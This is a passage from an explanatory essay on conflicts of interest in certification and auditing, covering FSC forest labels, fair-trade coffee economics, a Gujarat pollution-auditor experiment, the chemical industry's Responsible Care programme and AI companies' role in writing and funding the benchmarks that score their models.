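These investigations are much better evidence about the audits than about how common illegal wood is under the FSC label, which they can't show because Earthsight looked where it expected trouble. In both countries officials had recorded the violations, and Earthsight, a small group with no right to enter the companies' offices, pieced together the evidence from public records, satellite images and interviews. The certifiers had better access but reported nothing. Earthsight says this is mainly because the logging companies choose and pay their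 certifiers.

### Panama and Brussels

Members returned to the issue of false claims at an assembly in Panama in October 2025, three years after the narrow defeat in Bali. They passed 16 of the 36 motions put to the vote (FSC, 2025). One sets out a roadmap for a digital system to control volumes of certified wood. The economic chamber may have accepted it because a roadmap commits companies to less than a working system would.

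Another successful motion replaces fixed thresholds for protecting large unbroken forests with an approach based on conservation results. FSC had credited Greenpeace International with helping to strengthen protection for these forests. A fixed threshold can suit a particular place poorly, but anyone with a map can check whether a company has met it. Whether a company has achieved the intended conservation results is more open to dispute.

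FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) shows that members also proposed a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and a change in the voting shares of individuals and organisations. FSC's list of passed motions includes neither proposal. It also doesn't include Motion 28, which would have added conditions to the procedure for companies that want to make amends for past clearances. Soeprihanto (2025), in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, had urged members to reject the motion, arguing that Indonesia was already putting the procedure into practice.

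PEFC, FSC's main rival, has also faced challenges to its claims. In March 2026 Friends of the Earth and RimbaWatch, a Malaysian think tank, reported that timber certified under Malaysia's PEFC-endorsed scheme could still come from places with deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights. Friends of the Earth complained to the UK's advertising watchdog about PEFC's British website. Speare-Cole reported in November that PEFC agreed to revise its claims after the watchdog raised the complaint.

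The European Union's deforestation law may affect both labels more than any of their own votes. After several delays, it is due to take effect on 30 December 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). As adopted in 2023, it covers wood, coffee, cocoa, palm oil, soy, rubber and cattle. Importers must show that their goods were produced legally and did not come from land deforested after 2020, and they must identify the plots the goods came from.

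American cities gave the electrical code legal force and often let inspectors rely on UL's mark. The EU decided not to give forest labels that role. A company may use a certificate as supporting evidence when it assesses its risks, but it must still do its own checks. Earthsight had campaigned for this, arguing that certifiers apply lower standards than European timber law. FSC's members voted in Panama to seek more recognition in international regulation. The label may still save importers some work, since a certified supplier should already have much of the paperwork. But an importer of certified pine will have to find out where the trees grew, and it can't use the label as an excuse if the logging was illegal.

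## Fair-trade labelling: growth, dilution and a split

Fair-trade labels are mainly meant to raise the prices that small farmers in poorer countries receive for crops such as coffee, cocoa and bananas, whereas forest certification requires landowners to change how they work. A Dutch church group launched the Max Havelaar label in 1988, when coffee prices were low, and named it after a fictional character who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in the Dutch colonies. Groups elsewhere in Europe and in North America copied the idea. In 1997 they formed an umbrella body, now called Fairtrade International, according to *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022).

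### What the label promises

Buyers must pay at least a minimum price for anything they sell under the label. For contracts signed since 1 December 2026, the minimum for washed arabica is $2.00 a pound, up from $1.80, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026). Washed arabica makes up more than 80% of Fairtrade coffee. If the market price is higher, buyers pay that instead. On top of either price, they pay a premium of 20 cents a pound, and another 40 cents if the coffee is organic.

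The premium goes to the farmers' cooperative, whose members decide together how to spend it. They might build a clinic or pay for scholarships, and one Costa Rican cooperative hired a full-time agricultural technician. In 2024 coffee cooperatives earned €57 million in premiums.

To qualify, a cooperative has to be democratic, handle its money openly and limit its use of some pesticides. For certain crops Fairtrade International also certifies plantations, which must not use child or forced labour, must let workers bargain collectively and must pay at least the local minimum wage. FLO-CERT, a certification company that became independent of Fairtrade International in 2004, inspects the producers. Inspections were free until that year, but producers now have to pay for them.

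A certificate doesn't guarantee a sale. It lets a cooperative sell on fair-trade terms if it can find a buyer willing to accept them.

### One cooperative's sums

Suppose a cooperative harvests 400,000 pounds of washed arabica and certifies all of it, but finds fair-trade buyers for only 100,000 pounds. It sells the rest at the market price. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, give a formula for what it gains on each pound it harvests:

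gain per pound = *s* × (premium + shortfall) − *c*

Here *s* is the share of the crop sold on fair-trade terms, and *c* is the cost of certifying each pound. The shortfall is how far the market price falls below the minimum, or zero if the market price is higher.

In July 2026 the market price was above the minimum. The International Coffee Organization's *Coffee Market Report* (2026) put its composite price for April at about $2.66 a pound. At such prices the cooperative gains only the premium, which brings in $20,000 on 100,000 pounds. De Janvry and his co-authors estimated that certification cost Guatemalan cooperatives about 3 cents a pound in the 2000s. At that rate the cooperative pays $12,000 to certify its whole crop of 400,000 pounds. It keeps $8,000 of the premium, or 2 cents for each pound harvested.

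Now suppose that other cooperatives join until the supply of certified coffee doubles, but demand from fair-trade buyers stays the same. If every cooperative loses sales in proportion, this one sells 50,000 pounds on fair-trade terms. It earns $10,000 in premiums, still pays $12,000 for certification, and ends up $2,000 worse off than if it had never joined.

| Certified supply | Share sold as fair trade | Gain per pound, market at $2.00 or more | Gain per pound, market at $1.50 |
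|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 25% | 2.0¢ | 14.5¢ |
| Doubled | 12.5% | −0.5¢ | 5.75¢ |
| Quadrupled | 6.25% | −1.75¢ | 1.4¢ |

Membership is worth much more when coffee prices are low, but that is also when other cooperatives have the most reason to join. Fairtrade's rules don't limit how many can join. In theory, cooperatives keep joining until the average gain from membership over good and bad years is zero.

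### What farmers earned

De Janvry and colleagues checked this prediction against the records of a Guatemalan association that buys coffee from about 100 cooperatives a year. The records covered 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 sales between 1997 and 2009. Good coffee costs more with or without a label, so simply comparing the prices of labelled and unlabelled coffee is misleading. But the association sometimes sold part of a delivery on fair-trade terms and the rest on the ordinary market, so the researchers could compare two prices for the same coffee.

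The association sold only 13% to 28% of its certified coffee on fair-trade terms, and the share was lowest when the fair-trade price was furthest above the market. Sellers would want to sell the most on those terms when the gap was widest, so this pattern is good evidence of oversupply. During the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, the fair-trade price was about 60 cents above a market price of 61 cents, but the gain averaged only 10.4 cents a pound across all the certified coffee. After certification costs, the average gain over the whole period was 2.5 cents a pound, and between 2005 and 2009 the cooperatives lost 1.2 cents a pound. For a typical grower, the long-run gain was between $20 and $53 a year.

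These figures come from one association and leave out benefits other than price, such as credit. But the association's average share of fair-trade sales, 22%, was close to the few global estimates available. Cooperatives may also have had good reason to stay in the scheme during years when they lost money, because the minimum price would protect some of their sales in the next crisis.

Cooperatives would gain more if shoppers bought more labelled coffee. Many shoppers in two American experiments in 2008 and 2009 evidently liked the label but would not pay much for it. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports the experiments, which used bulk coffee in 26 stores of a grocery chain. In one, the Fair Trade label raised sales of two coffees by almost 10% compared with a generic placebo label at the same price. In the other, sales of the more expensive labelled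 coffee held fairly steady after an 8% price rise, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% rise, as shoppers switched to cheap coffee without the label.

The Costa Rican evidence is somewhat more favourable to fair trade. Dragusanu and colleagues followed 329 coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. Cooperatives said in interviews that growers often turned to certification when they had trouble selling their coffee, so a simple comparison with uncertified mills could make fair trade look worse than it was. The researchers instead measured how each mill's results changed over time, and whether certified mills did better when the minimum price rose further above the market price. When it did, certified mills earned higher prices and more revenue. Certification also made mills less likely to close. But for each extra cent between the fair-trade and market prices, a certified mill gained only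 0.11 cents on average, which implies that certified mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee on fair-trade terms.

The same study used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to estimate who received the money. After allowing for other differences, farm owners' incomes were 2.2% higher in districts with an average amount of fair-trade exports than in districts with none. Incomes were 2.6% lower for intermediaries, who transport, store and sell the coffee and earned about 40% more than farm owners. Unskilled workers, who made up 61% of the coffee workforce and were its poorest members, had no detectable gain. School enrolment did not improve either, although cooperatives commonly spent premiums on schools and scholarships.

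### Large companies join on easier terms

Fair trade grew far beyond church groups and small cafés. Worldwide sales rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to over $7 billion little more than a decade later, according to Jaffee and Howard's *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2016). Much of the growth came from large companies, and some rules became easier to meet over the same period.

At first, firms in the United States had to buy at least 5% of their supply of a product on fair-trade terms to use the label. The American certifier, TransFair USA, had dropped this rule by 2000, when Starbucks joined while buying less than 1% of its coffee on those terms. Small roasters that sold only fair-trade coffee complained that Starbucks could now benefit from their reputation at little cost. Certification also spread to plantations growing tea, flowers, bananas and other fruit.

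Buyers' relations with growers also changed. Raynolds (2009) describes a range of coffee buyers, from firms committed to fair trade's social aims to corporations that mainly care about price and product rules. She found that as the corporations' role grew, some relationships shifted from partnership towards traceability, where a buyer might know exactly which cooperative its beans came from but have little else to do with it.

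Dilution is the weakening of a standard's requirements as it grows or competes for members. It differs from capture, which can make a standard stricter, as when steel companies kept plastic conduit out of the electrical code. Dropping the 5% rule was an example of dilution. Starbucks didn't need to control the certifier to benefit from the change, because the certifier wanted more sales for farmers and so had its own reason to make joining easier.

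A standard can also become weaker without anyone rewriting it. The coffee price set in 1988 was not linked to inflation and hardly changed for nearly two decades. Jaffee and Howard calculated that it would have needed to be $2.70 a pound in 2014 to match its original value. The price that took effect in December 2026 is still below $2.70, even with the premium added.

Jaffee (2012) sees such changes as a form of co-optation, in which powerful institutions absorb a movement that challenged them and weaken its demands. He argues that when a movement relies mainly on labels, co-optation happens mostly through weaker standards. Companies can then use the label without meeting the movement's original demands.

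Defenders reply that stricter rules would have helped fewer farmers. If a company buys 100 million pounds of coffee a year and 1% of it is fair-trade, it buys as much fair-trade coffee as twenty small roasters that each buy 50,000 pounds and sell nothing else. The Guatemalan records support this reply, because the cooperatives there had too few buyers for their certified coffee. Turning away a large buyer would have left them selling more of it at the ordinary price.

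That is a good argument for letting a large company start with a small purchase, but a poor one for letting it stay at 1% indefinitely, since the company could still join if the minimum purchase rose each year. The argument also counts somewhat against a higher minimum price, given how shoppers reacted in the grocery experiment. But unroasted beans make up only part of the shop price, so a 10% rise in the price of beans should raise the shop price by less than 10%.

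### Fair Trade USA leaves over plantations

Fairtrade International would not certify plantations growing coffee, cocoa, sugar, honey, cotton or rice. Small farmers' groups strongly opposed opening these crops to plantations, because most of the groups already struggled to sell their own harvests. In 2011 certified small-farmer organisations sold only 31% of their output on fair-trade terms. That year TransFair USA renamed itself Fair Trade USA and broke away to certify plantations in any crop.

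Its chief executive, Paul Rice, argued that fair trade was leaving out plantation workers, whom he called "the poorest of the poor". Critics expected large companies to shift their purchases from cooperatives to plantations, which can supply more coffee from one place. In terms of the worked example, certified plantations would increase supply and lower *s* unless they also attracted new buyers.

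Rice was right that the existing system did little for hired workers. In *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Cramer, Johnston and colleagues studied coffee, tea and flower workers at 12 sites between 2010 and 2013. They recorded the location of every dwelling in the areas they chose, so their samples would include seasonal workers in temporary shelters, whom official lists often miss. They then interviewed 1,700 people away from their workplaces.

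In Ethiopia, coffee and flower workers in areas with a Fairtrade-certified producer earned less than 70% of the daily wage elsewhere. At the Fairtrade coffee site, 30% of workers earned less than 60% of the median wage, compared with under 5% at other coffee sites. In Uganda, average coffee wages were about the same in areas with and without a Fairtrade producer, but workers in Fairtrade areas earned less once the researchers allowed for differences such as schooling and farm size. Workers in those areas also had fewer days of work.

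The poorest people did not always benefit from the premium either. One tea cooperative used it to help fund a clinic that was free only to permanent factory workers, while temporary tea pickers had to pay. A coffee cooperative supported a school that turned away workers' children who owed fees.

Cramer and colleagues don't claim that certification lowered wages. The sites differed in many ways, and the Fairtrade areas may have paid less before certification. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that fair trade helps the poorest. They also give Fair Trade USA's plan only partial support. Large coffee farms in Ethiopia paid better than small ones, but certification can't explain their higher wages because they had no Fairtrade certificate. Flower workers in the Fairtrade area were badly paid even though Fairtrade had separate rules for hired labour.

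### Four labels and the companies' own

The break left American shoppers with four main fair-trade labels. Fairtrade International launched an American one to replace the partner it had lost. CLAC, a network of small producers in Latin America and the Caribbean, launched the Small Producers' Symbol. A Swiss certifier had already introduced Fair for Life in 2006. Jaffee and Howard compared their rules:

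| Label | Certifies coffee plantations | Minimum share a company must buy | Small producers' place in running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | Yes | None | None |
| Fairtrade America | No | None | Half the international assembly, 4 of 11 board seats |
| Fair for Life | Yes | Yes | None |
| Small Producers' Symbol | No | 5%, rising to 25% | Own the scheme |

In forestry, the industry's rivals to FSC started out with easier rules, but Jaffee and Howard point out that some of the newer fair-trade labels were stricter than the original. The Small Producers' Symbol set higher minimum prices, and Fair for Life inspected companies' labour practices in rich countries as well as poor ones. Shoppers can't easily tell the labels apart, though, and the organisations behind the strictest ones have less money to explain how they differ.

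Some companies preferred to write their own rules. Starbucks introduced its C.A.F.E. Practices buying standard in 2004, and de Janvry and colleagues mention Whole Foods' "Whole Trade" label. In 2016 Cadbury announced that it would move its chocolate from the Fairtrade mark to Cocoa Life, its parent company's programme. A year later the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's began to replace the mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". Under its plan, growers would have to apply for money they had previously controlled themselves, and a board set up by Sainsbury's would receive the applications. African producers objected. A company programme may pay farmers as much as an outside label would, or give them better advice, but the company can change the terms when it likes.

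### Half the votes

Growers had no vote in Fairtrade International when it began in 1997, unlike the groups in FSC's chambers. They pressed for a larger role for more than a decade and gradually gained one. By 2014 small producers held half the seats in the general assembly and four of the 11 on the more powerful board. CLAC spent nearly ten years preparing its own symbol, which may have strengthened the growers' position by showing that they could leave.

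Growers hold half the votes in the assembly, so the other members can't outvote them there, but growers can still be outvoted on the board. CLAC launched its own symbol despite this change, rather than rely on Fairtrade International alone. Most of the small American roasters committed to fair trade had already left TransFair USA, where growers had no seats. Giving growers more votes also did little for the pickers they hire. The members of a certified cooperative are farmers, and the rules for small producers were long based on the assumption that these farmers hired hardly anyone.

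The 2026 coffee price review shows how growers' new role can influence prices. Fairtrade International collected production costs from 57 cooperatives in 13 countries and received 610 responses to its consultation, 467 of them from producers. A committee with equal numbers of producer and commercial representatives made the final decision. It raised the minimum price, which many farmers had said mattered more to them than the premium, and left the premium at 20 cents.

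Raising the minimum price instead of the premium was also cheaper for buyers. While the market price is above $2.00, a higher minimum costs them nothing, whereas a higher premium would have immediately added to the cost of every pound. Fairtrade International (2026) gave the risk to demand and sales as a reason to keep the premium stable. For the cooperative that sells a quarter of its crop on fair-trade terms, an extra 5 cents of premium would have raised its gain from 2 cents a pound to 3.25 cents, if no buyers had left.

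A minimum price that has no effect when market prices are high can soon matter if they fall. Cocoa fell from about $12,000 a ton in 2024 to less than $6,000 by December 2025, when Fairtrade International announced a 45% increase in its minimum price (Comunicaffe, 2025). But Fairtrade International found in its coffee review that higher world prices had not consistently raised what farmers received.

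Fairtrade International also calculates "living income reference prices", estimates of what farmers would need to be paid to have a decent standard of living. In June 2026 the new reference price for cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire was 47% above the price farmers were getting, according to Ingredients Network (2026). In Ghana the gap was 10%. Companies can use the Fairtrade mark without paying these prices.

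## Conflicts of interest when the inspected pay the inspector

Coffee cooperatives have paid for their own Fairtrade inspections since 2004, and logging companies choose and pay the certifiers who audit their forests. An inspector who depends on such clients for her income has a conflict of interest, because her stake in the result could sway her judgement. Her contract is enough to show that the conflict exists, even if she is entirely honest.

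Suppose the law allows 150 milligrams of dust and soot per cubic metre of a factory's smoke, and the true figure is 160. An inspector who takes the factory's money and reports 160 has a conflict of interest, but it has done no harm. If she takes two readings, 160 and 148, and persuades herself that the lower one is more reliable, she is biased. If she writes down 148 without measuring anything, she commits fraud. If factory owners have instead used their influence over officials to get a limit of 200, they have captured the standard, and even a scrupulous inspector will pass the factory.

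Conflict-of-interest rules are based on an inspector's position, such as who pays her, because outsiders can find that out much more easily than her motives. A company with a stake in the result may write the test, pay for it, run it or choose what to publish. If it writes the test, it can choose one that favors its product, and even an honest laboratory will then report a favorable result. If it pays for the test, it can hire a different inspector next year. If it runs the test, it can pick a favorable day or sample. If it controls publication, it can commission ten honest tests and release only the best two.

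### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over the waste factories were dumping in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

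The plants could choose a lenient auditor, even though the government had set the pollution limits. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, and manufacturers complained that the regulator ignored them. In 2010 the High Court refused to scrap the scheme and ordered the regulator to act on the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

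By then Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had begun a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
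- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

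Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' figures in both groups. Under the old system, auditors put 7% of plants above the limit for dust and soot, while the colleges put 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. If plants had clustered there because they were meeting the limit as cheaply as possible, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

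The pattern held across eight pollutants in air and water. These figures follow from the researchers' estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The drop can't be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system. Many of the false reports evidently resulted from the auditors' conflict of interest rather than from a few dishonest people.

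### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

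The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had been far above the limits. These plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a plant's electricity cut off more than 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had been unwilling to punish anyone.

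The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

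The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and the pollution levels reported by auditors under the new system jumped just as the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

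Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees for the whole state in January 2015. The plants pay the fees, and software chooses the auditors, so neither side has any discretion. But 3ie, which supported the experiment, found that by 2019 the regulator still had not arranged for repeat readings on site, and its officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. The experiment therefore tested a stronger system than the one Gujarat introduced, and its results may not apply there.

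### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which had to let in an outsider, companies in the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at first assessed themselves. The industry's main trade association launched the programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The association required all its members to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A company could meet one code's requirement for continuing reductions in waste with a programme to use less office paper.

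Each company reported its progress to the association every year in a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes by the time King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The members and their association wrote the requirements, paid for the assessments, carried them out and controlled the results.

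King and Lenox could judge the members independently because US law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared facilities of similar size that made similar products. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members.

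There is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on emissions, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members improved more slowly than non-members in some of the analyses, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have appeared slower because they reported their emissions more fully or had already made the easy reductions. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

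King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked partly as a smokescreen. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a poor performer gains the programme's good name without doing the work. They proposed that "informed outsiders" should check members and punish offenders. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the programme responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

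Outside certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these methods to detect, but it clearly didn't make a large difference.

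One likely reason outsiders made so much difference in Gujarat and so little here is that Gujarat's auditors measured pollution. A certifier who examines a management system, by contrast, can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce waste even if its waste is growing. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice passed its findings about a member to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

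The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says third parties audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) lists large reductions since 2017, including 45% for sulphur oxides. It also lists a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, while the number of facilities reporting them grew by 14%. But the council chose which measures to print, and without figures for non-members, a reader can't tell how much the programme contributed to any of these changes.

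### Disclosure, pooled fees and random assignment

The easiest remedy is to disclose who paid for a report. Readers then know to be careful, but they don't know how far to discount the findings. In Gujarat everyone knew who paid the auditors. The regulator reacted by giving all the reports only a cursory review, so auditors gained little by being careful.

Publishing the results may do more. The neighbouring state of Maharashtra uses government tests to rate large plants from one to five stars and puts the ratings online. According to J-PAL, early results suggest that publicly rated plants are more likely to receive a formal legal notice from the regulator.

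Under pooled payment, a strict auditor earns as much as a lenient one. But somebody has to set the fee, and if it doesn't cover the cost of the work, auditors have a reason to make up their readings. Pooling also achieves little if plants can still choose their auditor, because they will choose a lenient one at the pool's expense. Charging the same fee for a pass or a fail, as UL did, has a similar weakness.

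Random assignment stops clients from shopping around. It works best where many auditors can do the same job, as with routine pollution readings. If an auditor needs months to understand a client's accounts or technology, assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and her colleagues suggest longer assignments for such work. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe, or demand one in return for a good report.

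India's August 2025 rules for environmental auditors adopt some of these remedies. They require random assignment and bar auditors from projects with which they have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for adding pooled fees, rotation and repeat audits. On 26 May 2026 the National Productivity Council, the public body in charge of the scheme, was still saying that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

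### Rotation, liability and repeat checks

Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for one client, so that the two don't grow too close and a new auditor has a chance to find old mistakes. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The plant still chose the next auditor, and a reputation for leniency helped a firm win new clients. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supported compulsory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the 2002 law that reformed auditing.

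An auditor who is liable for a false report can be fined, sued or stripped of her licence. This deters her if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than what she gains by lying. Suppose a false report is worth 20,000 rupees to her. If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed 2 million rupees, which a small firm might be unable to pay. If the chance is 20%, a penalty above 100,000 rupees is enough. Auditors in Gujarat had long faced decertification for filing inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone was checking. Lawsuits are also difficult because a farmer downstream would have to trace the damage to one plant and one false report.

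Repeat inspection raises the chance of detection, so it makes liability more effective. It also shows which auditors are accurate. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are nearly always lower than the second inspector's is suspect. Duflo and her colleagues argue that repeat checks alone would still be a weak incentive if plants could choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would keep getting work. They also warn that over a longer period the second inspectors might collude with the first.

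Of the six remedies, disclosure and rotation look weakest on this evidence, because Gujarat had a form of each while its auditors were making up readings. The other four support one another, so it is risky for a regulator to adopt only the convenient ones.

### When reputation is enough

Client-paid auditing has advantages. A company that hires an auditor will usually let her in, show her its records and explain how its equipment works, and the public pays nothing. AI companies offer similar access to the outside testers they hire. Without client-paid audits, there may be hardly any inspection. In March 2025, India's government said 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Public inspectors can have conflicts of interest too, and Mongabay-India notes that several of these boards get most of their revenue from issuing permits to the plants they regulate.

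Repeat business can also improve audits, because an auditor who returns every year learns where a plant's problems tend to be. Auditors who hope to stay in business must protect their reputations, since a report that nobody believes is worth little to the client who paid for it.

This last argument holds under fairly narrow conditions. Mistakes must come to light soon and be traceable to the auditor responsible. The people who rely on the report must be free to reject that auditor's work, and she must stand to lose more from their distrust than she gains by pleasing a client. Fire insurers came close to meeting these conditions when they paid for UL's tests.

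Gujarat's audit market met few of these conditions. Nobody routinely repeated the auditors' readings, and a plant could meet its legal duty with a report from any certified auditor. Even so, Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

Auditors can be unreliable even in a market with only a few large ones, which should do better because each has many clients to lose in a scandal. American credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, were few and famous, but their ratings proved unreliable in the financial crisis of 2008. Duflo and her colleagues cite a comparison of ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

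## AI companies as authors of the benchmarks that judge them

The factories in Gujarat could distort the readings of their smoke but not change the legal limit. An AI company often influences both the test and the result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a definition in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as a shared way to compare models. Several prominent benchmarks don't fit this definition, because a company wrote or paid for them. When that company releases a model, it usually runs the tests itself and puts the scores in its announcement.

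A company can raise its score without falsifying anything. It can choose the tasks, pay the author, see the questions early, pick the tools and the number of attempts, and publish only the results it likes.

### Writing the exam

Suppose model A completes 80% of coding tasks and 40% of legal ones, while model B completes 60% of each. A wins by 68% to 60% on a benchmark with 70% coding tasks and 30% legal ones, but B wins by 60% to 52% if those shares are reversed. The choice of tasks therefore decides the winner, even though nobody has cheated.

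OpenAI published two well-known benchmarks in 2025. HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each answer against those criteria. At the launch in May, OpenAI's o3 came first with 60%. GDPval, which followed in September, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which.

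OpenAI relied on experts in both cases, but it decided what to ask them. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and materials, and the model gets one try. Much of the difficulty of a real job is finding out what the client wants and revising the work when she changes her mind. Leaving that out probably makes every AI model look closer to a professional than it is.

Anyone can download HealthBench and run it on any model. OpenAI released only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, so outsiders can't fully check the scores it reports on the rest.

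### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that a research group announced in November 2024. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Only around then did the public learn that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of the deal:

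- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the solutions too, except to a "holdout" set of 50 problems, for which it receives only the questions.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

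Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about these terms. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have done so systematically. It wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online discussion of the affair, that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

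A company with the questions and answers could train a model on them. It could also train on similar problems, or test several versions of a model on FrontierMath and continue with the best. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to use the problems for training. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. But outsiders had to take this on trust. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told contributors that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the holdout problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

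The holdout set is a sensible check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions the company has than on the holdout problems, it has probably benefited from those solutions. But with only 50 holdout problems, chance alone can change the score a lot. For a model that solves about a quarter of both sets, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points would be within the usual margin of error. The check could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it would easily miss a small advantage.

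### Private questions, public design

Secrecy matters because language models are trained on much of the internet, including published tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Its training data probably included the older problems or solutions to them.

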